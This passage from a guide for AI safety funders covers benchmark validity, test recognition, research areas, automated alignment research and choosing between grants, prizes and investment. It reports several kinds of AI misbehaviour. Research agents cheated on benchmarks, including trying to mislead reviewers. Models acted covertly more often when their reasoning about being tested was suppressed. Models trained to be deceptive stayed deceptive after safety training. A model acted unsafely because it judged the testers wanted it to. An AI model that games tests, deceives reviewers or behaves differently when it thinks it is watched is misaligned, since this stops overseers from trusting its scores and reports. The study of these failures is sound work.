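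*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest later check, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Its results support the central finding for some subjects. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, and more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

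One of their examples is BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy scores on BBQ resembled their scores on reasoning tests more than their scores on other bias tests.

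Desai and colleagues also found that the way a benchmark is scored can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does, which complicates the method. Tests in which a language model grades free-form answers tended to rank models alike, even when they were meant to measure different things. Ren and colleagues' capability tests all have fixed correct answers, so jailbreak tests may look independent of capability partly because they are scored differently. The scoring difference can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench also uses a language model as grader and its scores still correlate with capability.

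Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often gave conflicting results. According to Desai and colleagues, a property such as bias may have several unrelated parts, so these conflicts don't prove that the benchmarks are badly designed. But a good score on one bias test is weak evidence of a good score on another. Tests of refusing harmful requests ranked models in nearly the opposite order from tests of not refusing harmless ones. A team can therefore raise a refusal score just by making a model refuse more requests, harmful or not.

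Correlations from small samples are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues first saw a strong trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64% across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. The R-Judge figure of 16% had been 85% on the first nine models. Their study has limits, including a single run of each model on each benchmark, but an applicant who reports a correlation from seven or nine models has provided very little evidence.

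Wang and colleagues also show that a model can look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Of 18 models, the safest by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on GPQA. Its AgentHarm score doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family.

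Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is some direct evidence that it does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which a model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its own situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. This difference is harder to interpret, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, then decided that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

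Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied smaller models that anyone can download. Across 35 of them, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real. The models may simply have become more careful when told that something was at stake. Several models that seemed good at spotting tests had mostly learned to recognize the format, such as multiple-choice questions, and did no better than chance once the researchers controlled for it.

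If more capable models are better at recognising tests and behave better when they do, a safety score will rise with capability even though real behaviour hasn't improved. Two opposite trends could also cancel out. For example, models might become more willing to deceive people as they get stronger, but also better at hiding it from testers. The benchmark would then show no relation to capability, and Ren and colleagues' method would classify it as a good one. Nayan and colleagues found only a weak link between their models' size and ability to recognise tests, so the problem is probably most serious for the strongest commercial systems.

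### What to ask applicants to report

An applicant who proposes a new benchmark should report its correlation with capability, the margin of error, and the list of models used. About 20 models from several developers would be a reasonable minimum, with separate results for recent ones. The applicant should also report scores for a model that always refuses or always gives the same answer, and for a weak model that tries to do harm and fails. These checks matter most when money will depend on the score, as with a prize.

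An applicant who proposes a safety method should test one model with and without it. A third version, given the same amount of ordinary extra training, shows how much any additional training would have achieved. The results might look like this for a method to prevent jailbreaks (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Original model | With the method | With ordinary extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
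| Jailbreak attempts resisted | 60% | 80% | 62% |
| Harmless requests answered | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Score on general capability tests | 70% | 70% | 73% |

The method resists 18 points more jailbreaks than ordinary extra training does, refuses slightly more harmless requests, and adds nothing to general capability. If its capability score had risen to 76%, the funder would want to know whether the method is also a better way to train models and, if so, would have to include the resulting speed-up in AI capabilities in its estimate of net benefit. Capability tests should include the skills that the method is most likely to improve, because an average over a dozen subjects can hide a large gain in programming.

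Applicants who test behaviour should also report how often models appeared to recognise the test, and whether the results hold when the tasks look more like real use. Li and colleagues have published their tools, which work with any benchmark built on the testing framework Inspect. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of stated suspicion doesn't by itself show that models failed to recognise the test.

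Most of this is affordable for a small team. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips for their whole study, and they have published the results for every model and question. A team with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the scores with theirs. Testing the strongest commercial models costs more and may need the developer's permission, so a funder that wants those results should provide for both in the grant.

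## Choosing which research areas to fund

A funder usually has to choose research areas before it has any proposals to assess. For each area, it can ask how much the research would lower the risk from AI if it succeeded, how much the work would speed up capabilities, and whether AI companies would pay for it anyway. If companies would pay for it anyway, a grant can achieve almost nothing, even if the research is excellent.

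A grant can displace work that a company would have done anyway, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a foundation pays $1m for a safety method that a company would otherwise have developed and published nine months later. The grant only makes the method available nine months earlier. If the company then moves its own safety staff to capabilities research, the grant has helped to fund that research too.

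A grant to outside researchers can still be worthwhile when companies do similar work. A company may keep its method secret, or it may have a reason to make a test easy because it is testing its own product.

### What AI companies already publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers found the papers by searching the companies' websites and a preprint server, and assigned each to the area it fitted best.

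| Area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback, including RLHF and scalable oversight | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, including formal guarantees | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Safety of interactions between AI systems | 0 |
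| Control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned) | 0 |

Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how work in each area could help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation, and make its products more useful. They concluded that companies will probably keep neglecting model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. For example, when several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to tell which company is to blame, so no single company gains much by preventing it.

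Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. A commenter on the forum version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* asked why control wasn't on the neglected list, since it had no papers and companies seemed to have little incentive to work on it. Delaney and colleagues had found nothing in control research that conflicts with companies' interests, and thought companies would take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. A foundation therefore has good reason to pay for the early experiments on control and then leave the area to the companies.

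Paper counts are a crude measure, since they don't reflect quality. This count also missed DeepMind's research on cooperation between AI systems because it didn't match the search criteria. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders can't identify good grants from their map alone, because it doesn't show how promising or harmful each area might be.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a newer and broader count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They used a language model to identify 1,178 safety and reliability papers by five companies and six American universities, up to March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes uses or harms after release, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. The universities published 53 papers on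 misinformation, while the companies published eight. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the companies' preoccupation with existential risk. A foundation preoccupied with existential risk could easily neglect the same topics.

Company research is also getting harder to identify. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found Google DeepMind's name on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. But Google DeepMind led only 42 of these, fewer than the training programme MATS (48) or the Canadian institute Mila (46) led. Company researchers evidently contribute to a lot of work led by other organisations, so a funder should ask who is already paying for their time.

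### Robustness to misuse

A chatbot that is harder to trick is less likely to help someone design a biological weapon. The benchmark correlations suggest that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't simply rise with general capability. Robustness can make a model more cautious and therefore slightly worse at ordinary tasks.

Delaney and colleagues expect companies to pay for it anyway. Sydney's threats embarrassed Microsoft, and nobody will use AI for surgery or driving until it copes reliably with unusual situations. Companies also have good reason to hide their defences from attackers, so the ten papers probably understate how much of this work they do. Outside money is more useful for independent attacks on finished products, or for defences against disasters that would harm the public far more than the company.

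### Interpretability

Some experimental evidence suggests that researchers might be able to catch a deceptive model. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers located concepts such as deception and unsafe code inside a medium-sized language model, and changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. The researchers acknowledged that this showed only that the approach might be useful for safety.

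People who understand a network better may also design better ones, as the H3 and Hyena cases suggest. Explainability laws give companies a reason to pay for interpretability research, and so does the chance to attract technical staff with impressive results. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suspect that this reflects its values and history more than commercial incentives. If Anthropic's priorities changed, much of the published company work could stop. Universities are a natural alternative, because researchers can improve many interpretability methods without access to the largest models.

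### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't judge. Training these systems with RLHF would reward answers that only look right. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour methods that improve products quickly and neglect slower ones, such as debate between AI systems, so there is room for outside funding.

Methods for judging very difficult work can also speed up capabilities, because they can be used to train models to do that work. In one proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted AI, researchers train a stronger AI to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. If this works, each round produces a more capable AI.

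Stephen Casper, who would stop this research altogether, told Shapira that if he secretly wanted his company to deploy powerful systems more recklessly, this is exactly what he would present to the public as safety research. His remark is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that the research does harm. Still, a funder could avoid part of the problem by supporting experiments on how oversight fails, which help developers less than a better training method would.

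### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers have to get the best performance they can from it, so they often train it further or give it extra tools. Delaney and colleagues note that this may teach people how to make models more capable in general. For example, the testing organisation METR has studied whether AI agents can copy themselves and operate independently, and the same methods might help anyone trying to build better agents. Developers can also use a clear test as a target when improving their models.

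They still want governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations, however much companies spend, because companies benefit from tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Outside testers who depend on the companies for work have a similar incentive, as financial auditors sometimes do. A foundation can remove this incentive by paying testers directly, and can also let them keep their test tasks and their methods for improving a model's performance private.

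### Demonstrations of misaligned behaviour

Model organisms let researchers study a failure before it appears in a powerful system. Delaney and colleagues cite a case in which models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after ordinary safety training. Such experiments usually involve simpler models than the best ones available, so they offer developers few ideas for better products.

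Companies also have reasons to avoid this research, since the results could alarm the public, encourage regulation, or help a court find that a company knew its product might be unsafe. The commenter who asked about control disagreed about regulation, arguing that a company that tried and failed to produce misaligned models would have evidence that regulation was less necessary. Anthropic pioneered this research despite the incentives and may continue it. A demonstration can mislead, because a failure that researchers deliberately trained into a model may never arise naturally. Funders should therefore ask applicants how their experiment resembles real training.

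### Theory and formal guarantees

Some researchers want a stronger reason to trust an AI than that nobody has found anything wrong with it. They try to prove mathematically that a system's risk stays below some limit, or to define ideas such as "agency" and "optimisation" precisely enough to design AI around them. This work rarely improves current products, and a provably safe system might be less capable than its competitors, so companies have little reason to pay for it.

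It is much less clear whether this theoretical work will produce anything in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a main supporter of the work on agency, has largely given up on it for that reason. Research on proofs about AI systems is also less neglected than the two company papers suggest, since ARIA, a British government agency, put £59m into it. If theory did lead to a new way of building AI that was both safe and powerful, it would also advance capabilities. A large funder can reasonably make some small, speculative grants here, provided it judges them by whether they settle a question about AI safety and not by how elegant the mathematics is.

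### Safeguards for open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it without the developer seeing. Casper makes these models harder to misuse by attacking them during training, either by altering their internal workings or by retraining them on harmful data, so that their safeguards can withstand similar attacks later. If researchers could make open-weight safeguards ten times more resistant in the next few years, he might leave technical work entirely and move to governance.

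His aim is to build "dumber systems that are safer because they're dumb in certain domains", and unlearning is appealing for the same reason. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment that left a model doing little better than guessing on dangerous biology and cybersecurity, with small losses elsewhere.

Companies already pay for some unlearning because European privacy law can require them to remove personal data. Google DeepMind's competition for new unlearning methods drew more than a thousand teams. Casper's worry about alignment also applies to his own research. A company that trusted its safeguards might let people download a much stronger model, and nobody could withdraw it if the safeguards failed. Still, this area is less likely than most to help anyone build that stronger model.

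These are rough ratings for the seven areas, and a single project may differ a lot from its area.

| Area | How it could lower risk | Likely speed-up | Would companies pay? | Best use of outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to misuse | Fewer people get dangerous help | Low | Mostly | Independent attacks on products |
| Interpretability | Exposes deception | Usually low, occasionally high | Partly, especially Anthropic | University work on smaller models |
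| Scalable oversight | Catches errors that people miss | Could be high | Yes, if ready to use | Experiments on how oversight fails |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Warn people when to stop | Low to moderate | Yes, with a conflict of interest | Independent testers |
| Demonstrations of misalignment | Give early evidence of failures | Low | Rarely | Failures that could arise in real training |
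| Theory and formal guarantees | Stronger grounds for trust | Low unless it succeeds | Rarely | Small, long-term bets |
| Open-weight safeguards | Limit misuse after download | Low | Partly, for privacy | Resistance to harmful retraining |

### Automated safety research

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and hallucination. For each problem, the researchers chose a small open-weight model and three to five benchmarks. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellows programme.

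Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. An agent read the survey and the other agents' results, then proposed a way to train the model.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its explanation afterwards.
3. Monitors checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
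4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.
5. A separate program scored the model, and the agent started again.

On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would get 25%, rather than the ordinary average of 30%, and a method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would get zero.

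The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their leading methods beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and their selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The models behaved better in nearly all of the automated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. When agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others, so the variety of tests mattered.

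Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten problems. The researchers had up to eight hours each and averaged two and a half years' experience. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. The comparison isn't fair, as Chen and colleagues say, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips.

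The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in some they imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts and warn that an agent trying harder to escape detection might succeed.

In a further test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This took only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten problems.

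Chen and colleagues caution that good scores on known failures may not mean good behaviour in real use. They didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They tested general ability only in mathematics, academic knowledge and following instructions, and rejected only methods that clearly reduced those abilities. A method that made a model more capable would have passed, so the study gives little information about capabilities externalities.

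The agents' procedure would work just as well for capabilities research. Given a programming benchmark instead of the deception benchmark, the same agents would search for ways to train models to program better. Capabilities research may even gain more, because its results are easier to measure. Chen and colleagues expect some serious alignment failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. Experiments on these failures would take much longer than 30 minutes, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

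*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes a more worrying difference between alignment and capabilities research. Important parts of alignment research have no clear right answer and are hard for people to supervise. Automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then trust an unsafe system. A mistake in capabilities research is more likely to show up as a model that performs badly.

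Even if automation sped up both kinds of research equally, people would have less time to check each advance. A funder therefore needs to help safety research gain more from automation than capabilities research does:

- **Access.** Only Anthropic could have run the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8. Outside safety researchers will fall behind if they have to use older models than the companies' capabilities teams, so a funder should negotiate early access for its grantees.
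- **Computing power.** Short experiments are cheap, but a failure that takes days to appear needs many long runs. Paying for those runs helps most when the grant reserves the computing power for safety work.
- **Tasks that are easy to check.** Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Each good test gives automated safety researchers another problem they can work on.

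Grants for tests have a further advantage, because companies can already automate research against existing benchmarks. A foundation that pays for another jailbreak defence may get something an agent could produce in a weekend. It would do better to pay people to find failures that nobody can measure yet, and to check automated results on the harder problems. Building a better general-purpose research agent is capabilities research, even if the agent is first used on a safety problem.

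### What alignment researchers think

Alignment researchers mostly accept some risk of speeding up capabilities, according to *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which covered about 125 of them. AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, ran the survey. It recruited nearly all respondents through a LessWrong post and gave $40 to charity for each eligible one.

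Alignment researchers who rated the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done" on a five-point scale generally disagreed with it. They also disagreed that "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." But they expected other alignment researchers to agree with such statements, so a funder who asks what the community thinks may hear a stricter view than most of its members hold.

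Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think capabilities research is already moving too fast for alignment work to speed it up much. The survey didn't ask about that, and its wording allows a simpler explanation. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so even someone who would reject half of all proposals could disagree that such research should never happen. About two-thirds of respondents also supported pausing or slowing AI development, which suggests they care about its speed.

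Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory. Work on getting AI to solve alignment came in between, though respondents answered two years before Chen and colleagues' results. Most didn't believe that existing research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues take this as a reason to fund neglected approaches, which AE Studio also wants to do. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is quicker and more prestigious.

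Neither this survey nor Ajeya Cotra's included a question about how much acceleration would be too much. A funder could ask researchers this about specific projects, for example whether a new oversight method would still be worth having if it made AGI arrive a week sooner.

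## Choosing between grants, prizes, purchase commitments and investment

After choosing a research area, a funder has to decide what its money will pay for. A grant pays people to try something, and a prize pays whoever succeeds. With a purchase commitment, the funder promises to buy a product if it meets a stated specification. With an investment, the funder buys part of a company in the hope that it will grow.

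| Instrument | What it pays for | Who bears the risk of failure | How it can end up paying for capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Effort | The funder | Researchers propose safety work that is close to their capabilities work |
| Prize | A result | The competitors | The most capable model wins |
| Purchase commitment | A product that people use | The maker, until it has something to sell | The specification rewards usefulness along with safety |
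| Investment | Growth | The funder and the other investors | The company needs revenue, so it builds what most customers want |

Who bears the risk of failure affects who can take part. A grant lets a graduate student spend a year on an idea that may not work. If nobody wins a prize, the funder keeps the money, but every competitor has paid for an attempt. Someone who spends $50,000 on a one-in-ten chance of winning needs a prize of more than $500,000 to expect a profit. Prizes therefore suit people who can afford to lose or who mainly want the recognition. In AI, the organisations that can most easily afford a failed attempt are often the companies that lead in capabilities.

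### Grants, and the cost of changing a researcher's topic

Many funders hope that grants will draw capabilities researchers into safety. The best evidence on what it costs to get scientists to change topics comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied special calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but in these calls it sets aside roughly $2–3m for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

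Myers looked at about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call. For each, he recorded the money on offer, whether the scientist applied, and how closely the call resembled the scientist's earlier papers. He measured resemblance with a text-matching program that rated two documents as similar if both made heavy use of the same rare terms. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to any one call. Large sums also attract rivals, which puts some applicants off. To allow for this, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying, added up the predictions for each call to estimate the competition, and repeated the analysis with that estimate included.

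A project's resemblance to scientists' earlier work mattered much more to them than money. They needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from that work. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and developing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimates that a scientist would want to expect roughly $4m before changing direction by 30%, more than any common type of NIH grant pays. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work is closest to a funding call affects the chance of applying about a hundred times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

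Myers also checked whether the winners did different research afterwards. He compared applicants with equally good proposals but different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. The calls may still have been worth the extra cost, because the scientists who answered them were so productive.

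The dollar figures don't apply to AI. A single piece of medical laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas a machine learning researcher can use the same chips for a new topic, but a researcher at an AI company may have to give up a very large salary. The preference for familiar work probably carries over, and it creates a problem that Myers had no reason to consider, because the safety topics that are easiest for capabilities researchers to move to are also the most likely to speed up capabilities. For example, if a foundation invites capabilities researchers to apply for safety money, a specialist in reinforcement learning is more likely to propose a better way of training models on human feedback than a study of deceptive models.

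A carefully worded call can exclude some of those proposals, but it won't make distant topics more attractive. A funder could instead support people who haven't yet specialised, or pay an established researcher's salary for a year of retraining without expecting results. Myers points out that almost no major science funder pays for the change of direction itself. Because the effect of a grant fades, a permanent university post in AI safety may do more than several two-year projects.

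### Prizes need a target that somebody can check

The economics blog Marginal Revolution says that prizes work best for "a well-defined end, where success is easy to measure". Competitors have to guess what the judges want if the target is vague, and they are paid for the wrong work if it is precise but wrong. Security bounties avoid both problems because an engineer can usually confirm that a reported flaw is real. The competition list *Challenges or prizes related to top problems* includes a bounty from the platform huntr for flaws in AI and machine learning software.

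A prize with a precise target can still reward capability. Suppose a foundation offers $1m for the highest score on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge whose scores closely track general capability. A company could win by entering its newest model without doing any safety research, while a university team that greatly improved a small model would lose. To prevent this, the foundation could give every team the same model, base the prize on how much they improve its score, and disqualify entries that raise general capability by more than a set amount.

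The ARC Prize shows how well a clear target can work, in this case for capabilities. It rewards progress on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that test whether an AI can work out unfamiliar rules. Its *Competitions* page is headed "Make AGI Progress, Win Prizes", and one goal of the 2026 contest is to "accelerate the discovery of AGI". According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, although the top-scoring team received only $25,000. The grand prize required a score of at least 85% at a cost of about $2.50 per puzzle. The best entry scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, so the organisers did not award the grand prize.

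To keep the biggest models from winning automatically, the organisers also block internet access during the final test, so competitors can't use a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers. The *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible system with a perfect score. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that this commercial model scored 62.7% in its standard set-up in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, in a test separate from the competition. Safety funders could copy the private test questions, the limit on cost and the ban on outside models. ARC Prize also makes competitors publish their solutions, which would help a safety method spread but spreads capability improvements just as effectively.

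SafeBench, a competition run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, paid for new safety tests instead of high scores on existing ones. Schmidt Sciences funded its three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The rules, in the center's *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*, required benchmarks to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities". Judges considered how clearly each entry assessed safety, whether progress on it would be beneficial, and how easy it was to evaluate. They chose the winners from nearly a hundred entries, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

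Four of the eight winners measure abilities that could be dangerous:

- **Cybench** sets 40 professional-level hacking tasks.
- **CVE-Bench** tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web software.
- **BioLP-bench** asks models to find and correct mistakes in biological laboratory instructions.
- **The Situational Awareness Dataset** has more than 13,000 questions about how well a model understands itself and its situation.

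These tests are useful as warnings, and government institutes in the United States and Britain have used Cybench on leading models. But they fit the judges' second criterion badly, since a model that improves on Cybench has become better at hacking. AgentDojo, which also won $50,000, separates safety from capability more clearly. It gives AI agents 97 realistic tasks and more than 600 security tests. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) explains that it measures both the agents' usefulness and their security under attack, so an agent can't do well on both by refusing to work.

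SafeBench probably also paid for some research that would have happened anyway, because it accepted any suitable benchmark published after the competition opened. Competitors also run the risk that a contest will be cancelled, however good their work is. The Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML safety benchmark ideas* describes an earlier contest that offered up to $500,000 in total. A commenter later wrote that the organisers had cancelled it and that the funding had probably been cut. A funder can remove this risk by setting the money aside before the contest starts.

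### A prize for ideas

Some safety problems are too poorly understood for a benchmark. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unconnected to the ARC Prize, offered prizes for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means training a model to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the right answer. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the researchers considered the problem unsolved because, for every training method they had thought of, they could describe a case in which the model would give a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better.

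In the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest, competitors proposed training methods and judges looked for cases in which they would fail, so the judges could assess proposals even though nobody had a solution. Competitors submitted arguments rather than scores, so having a larger model gave nobody an advantage. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards from the first 30 proposals. By the end, the centre had received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions.

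The contest didn't solve the problem. The centre later published a paper on a different open question, how to formalise the "presumption of independence", which had become central to its approach. The prize bought many partial ideas and introduced the centre to people who could produce them, for about $1,400 per proposal. That seems a reasonable price, but it leaves out the time experts spent finding flaws in 197 proposals, and a funder without such experts couldn't have run the contest.

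### Purchase commitments and the vaccine example

Prize winners can collect their money even if nobody uses their work. An advance market commitment, the best-known kind of purchase commitment, pays only when there is a product to buy. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* (Pinsent, 2024) summarises the case of pneumococcal vaccines. In the 2000s pneumococcal disease killed hundreds of thousands of people a year, but companies invested little in suitable vaccines because the countries that needed them couldn't pay.

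Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5bn to change that. A manufacturer whose vaccine met the specification could sell it for up to $3.50 a dose and receive another $3.50 from the fund for each early dose. In return, it had to keep supplying the vaccine at the lower price for years. The fund could top up about 430 million doses. If no manufacturer had met the specification, the donors would have kept their money. But companies already sold a pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries, so the donors were mainly paying for a suitable version and the factories to make it, rather than for a new scientific discovery.

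No AI safety funder seems to have made a comparable promise. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council calls for "market-shaping policies" to help scale up tools for overseeing and auditing AI, but doesn't propose a purchase commitment. It also cites an estimate that the market for these tools will be worth $276bn by 2030. If that is even roughly right, many customers will pay for them without a foundation's help, and a commitment should cover only the tools those customers neglect.

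Whether a purchase commitment could work depends on whether anyone can write the specification. These are three possible attempts, with invented figures:

| Product | Possible specification | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for AI agents | Catches 95% of harmful actions in secret test records, with one false alarm per 10,000 harmless actions | Agents may do harm in ways the records don't include |
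| Safeguard for open-weight models | Still blocks dangerous biology answers after experts spend $10,000 on retraining the model | Attack methods improve, so the test needs regular updates |
| Aligned general assistant | Does what its developer intends, in every situation | Nobody can test every situation |

The safeguard is the most promising, because the funder can test it by hiring people to attack it. The monitor is harder. A company whose agents take ten million harmless actions a day would still get 1,000 false alarms a day, so even this demanding specification might not produce a tool that people want. More capable models are also better at telling safe behaviour from unsafe, so manufacturers might spend the money on a stronger model. The funder could prevent that by specifying which model the monitor must run on. For the general assistant, the funder would have to rely on measures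 of customer satisfaction, and would then be paying for an ordinary product.

A purchase commitment can also reward adoption, which research grants can't do. For example, a foundation could pay $10,000 a year for each of the first 500 hospitals or small companies that use an approved safeguard, at a cost of up to $5m a year. It should check that the safeguard is in regular use, because some customers would otherwise install it and then switch it off.

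### Investment and the need for revenue

A charitable investor can get its money back and use it again, and a company with paying customers can keep going after a grant would have ended. But the company also has to grow. Suppose investors value a start-up that detects deception in AI models at $40m and hope for ten times their money. If buyers value such companies at ten times their yearly revenue, the start-up will need $40m a year in sales. To earn that from deception tests, it would have to charge ten frontier AI developers $4m each. It could instead turn the same technology into a tool for improving chatbots and sell it to 2,000 ordinary companies for $20,000 each. The founders may then put most of their engineers on the chatbot tool, even if they care about deception as much as before.

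Anthropic was founded partly out of worry about AI risk, but its computing bill is now so large that only customers and investors can pay it. A foundation that buys shares at this stage has little influence, and most of its money will support the general business.

Special terms can reduce the pressure, but companies can change them. OpenAI capped its investors' profits, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. When it planned to restructure in 2025, former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. According to the Center for AI Safety, they argued that the plan would weaken the non-profit's control and might remove the cap. OpenAI changed the plan so that the non-profit kept control, but it still removed the cap. A small investor should therefore prefer a contract that the company can't change alone, such as one that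 gives other developers the right to license its safety tools at a fixed price.

Companies are least drawn towards capabilities work when their customers want protection for its own sake. A bank loses money if an outsider tricks its AI agent into sending funds to the wrong account, so it has a reason to buy a product that only prevents this. Ordinary investors can see that demand too, so before a foundation invests in a company selling such a product, it should find out whether they have turned the company down, and why.

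### Matching the instrument to the problem

The choice depends mainly on how much the funder can say in advance about success:

1. If nobody can describe a successful result yet, give a grant. This covers most early work on deception, power-seeking and the theory of alignment.
2. If the funder can describe the result and check it at reasonable cost, and many people can afford to try, offer a prize.
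3. If the result has to be a working product, and the people who need it can't or won't pay enough, promise to buy it.
4. If customers will pay for the protection itself but the company can't raise enough money elsewhere, invest.

Before using a prize or a purchase commitment, the funder should ask whether a team could win by entering the most capable model on the market with no safety work. If so, the funder should choose a different target, or give grants until somebody finds one.

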